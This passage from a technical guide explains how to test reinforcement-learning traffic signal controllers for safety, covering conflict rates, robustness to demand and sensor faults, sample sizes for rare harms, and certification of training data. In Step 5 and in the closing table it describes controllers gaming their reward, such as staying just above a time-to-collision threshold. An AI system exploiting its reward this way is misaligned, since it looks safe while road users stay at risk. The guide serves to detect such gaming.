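At the intersection, the designer should list conflicts and waits by hour, approach and type of road user, and divide conflicts by the number of people exposed. One conflict an hour among 20 pedestrians puts each person at ten times the risk of four conflicts an hour among 800 drivers. Under plan B, the two worst of the ten typical hours contain 21 of the 50 conflicts. If those hours always fall in the evening peak, the controller has a fault specific to that period, and averaging over more test hours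 will not remove it.

### Step 5: Score safety with a measure outside the reward

A controller trained to limit short times to collision needs to be tested on a different measure, such as hard braking, post-encroachment time or the severity of each conflict. Changing the threshold is also useful. If training counts only conflicts with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, a cluster of encounters at 1.6 seconds suggests that the controller has learned to stay just above the threshold instead of learning safer timing.

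Tetteh and Fleming's racing results show how much a training score can differ from performance on the real task. One version of their method had a return of 31.8 late in training, but that figure included the CLIP bonus. In a test that counted only the simulator's own reward, the same version earned 0.06.

### Step 6: Change the demand and break the sensors

The signal-control robustness study trained one controller on a single traffic pattern and another on three. Both beat optimised actuated control on every movement when tested on the first controller's training pattern. The researchers then tested both controllers on new patterns, measuring dissimilarity on a scale where 0 means identical.

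Both controllers did well on most movements when tested on a new traffic pattern at a distance of 0.216 from the first controller's training traffic. At a distance of 0.603, the controller trained on one pattern delayed the main eastbound movements more than actuated control did, while the one trained on three patterns still did better than actuated control on most movements. Training on more varied traffic probably helped, but being closer to the test traffic may have helped too, since one of the three training patterns was only 0.349 from the hardest test pattern. The study measured only delay, and every left turn was protected, so it doesn't show whether conflicts rise when demand changes.

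In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied faults other than demand. They trained controllers in one simulator and tested them in a second that differed in one respect at a time, using 33 such settings on ten road networks. Signal changes that came 20 to 60 seconds after the controller's decision increased travel time the most. Failed detectors had the smallest typical effect of the sensor faults, but even the best available remedy often made matters worse. Designers should therefore test the remedy as well as the fault.

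In one group of settings, the controllers' scores came from a hidden objective that could include near misses and emissions. Controllers trained on the ordinary reward always scored worse than those trained on the hidden objective. This is a useful warning, but the score combines everything into one number, so it does not show how many extra near misses occurred.

A sensor test should set both the share of lanes with a fault and the share of vehicles missed in those lanes. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports that missing more vehicles per lane hurt the controller much more than spreading the fault to more lanes, and that adding data from connected vehicles made it less sensitive to faults. At the intersection, the designer should repeat the conflict count under each fault using the simulator's true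 vehicle positions, because the faulty detectors will also miss conflicts.

### Step 7: Run enough trials for rare harms

Suppose a harm has probability $p$ in each independent trial. The chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

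A hundred trials without harm are still compatible with a 3% harm rate. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without harm, and more if any harm occurs.

| Harms seen | 95% upper bound on the rate | Trials to rule out more than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7,800 |

The same rule applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If only 100 of the 3,000 clean trials took place at night, the bound for night is still 3%. Trials must also be independent, so 3,000 decisions during one traffic jam do not count as 3,000 trials. The bound also assumes that the detector catches every harm. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to $6/n$.

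This kind of test is impractical for deaths on real roads. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to self-driving cars. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars' death rate is no higher than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

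### Step 8: Compare with the existing controller

Suppose the present signal controller averages 6 conflicts an hour and the new one 5. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the designer needs about

$$n = (\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_1^2)\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\mu_0 - \mu_1}\right)^2$$

hours under each controller, where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the average conflicts per hour and $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_1^2$ are their variances. Plan B's ten typical hours have a variance of 13.3, well above the 5 that a Poisson distribution would give. If the present controller varies in proportion, its variance is 16, and $n$ is about 181 hours.

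Suppose the designer simulates 200 hours of each controller and measures an average of 6 conflicts an hour for the old one and 5 for the new one. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{29.3/200} = 0.38$, so the 95% lower bound on the improvement is $1 - 1.645 \times 0.38$, or about 0.37 conflicts an hour. By this measure, the new controller is safer.

But the test has not shown that it meets the limit of 5, because the upper bound on its own average is 5.4. A controller whose true average is exactly at the limit will almost never pass such a test, which is another reason to train to a slightly tighter limit. With a true average of 4.5 and the same variance, about 330 hours would give an 80% chance of passing. Running both controllers on identical simulated traffic usually reduces the hours needed to compare them, since a busy hour raises both counts.

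Detecting a change in real crashes takes far longer. If a new controller cut crashes from 4 a year to 3.2 at one junction, the same formula with Poisson counts gives about 70 years of data under each controller. Using 70 similar junctions for each controller could provide that data in one year.

### Testing the training data

Some controllers learn only from recorded episodes, so a designer can check the records before training begins. Haroon and Fleming train a network on pairs of short clips, labelled only with which clip is safer, and use it to score whole episodes. They then draw 200 episodes at random and ask only whether each one exceeded the safety budget.

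The test starts with the best-scoring 15% of the records, which should contain about 30 of the 200 labelled episodes. If no more than 4 of those 30 exceeded the budget, the test certifies that at most 25% of that selection is unsafe. It then repeats the check on larger selections, stopping at the first failure. The chance of a false certificate is at most 10%.

That 10% applies to every run of the procedure, including runs that produce no certificate. On one task with poor data, fewer than 1% of draws produced a certificate, and every one of those certificates was false. The designer should therefore also estimate how often such data would produce a certificate.

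Controllers that copied the selected episodes stayed within budget on 12 of 15 tasks, although the procedure issued a certificate on only 4. A controller trained on mostly safe episodes can still be unsafe. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, but the controller's cost averaged 58.9 against a budget of 20.

The certified data did help another method. When Haroon and Fleming retrained the constrained decision transformer on certified selections from the four tasks, all 36 runs stayed within budget. When trained on all the data, the same method had exceeded the budget by nearly 50% on the two navigation tasks. If a controller exceeds every limit it is given, it is worth checking its training records for the cause.

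### From symptom to next check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts rise with the performance weight | The reward still pays for the trade | Calculate the break-even point, then try a gate or multiplier |
| Conflicts ignore changes to the limit | The limit never binds, or clipping or normalisation cancels the penalty | Inspect the rewards after all processing |
| Removing the constraint changes nothing | The limit is too loose or in the wrong units | Recalculate it for the step length and discount factor |
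| Conflicts and throughput both fall | The controller is doing less | Compare conflicts per vehicle and the number of phase changes |
| The average is fine but some hours are bad | Quiet hours offset dangerous ones | Limit each hour, or the worst share of hours |
| The trained measure improves and the separate one worsens | Reward hacking | Replay the worst runs and look for the missing quantity |
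| A small group waits longer | The group has little weight in the reward | Set a separate limit on its wait |
| Results hold only on the training traffic | Too little variety in training | Retrain on several demand patterns and test on a new one |
| Conflicts rise only when detectors fail | The controller trusts bad counts | Test a switch to fixed timing when readings disagree |
| The multiplier keeps rising | The limit is impossible, or the safety measure reads too high | Train for safety alone and check the measure against labelled cases |
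| Training runs disagree widely | Chance, or an oscillating multiplier | Add runs and plot the multiplier over time |
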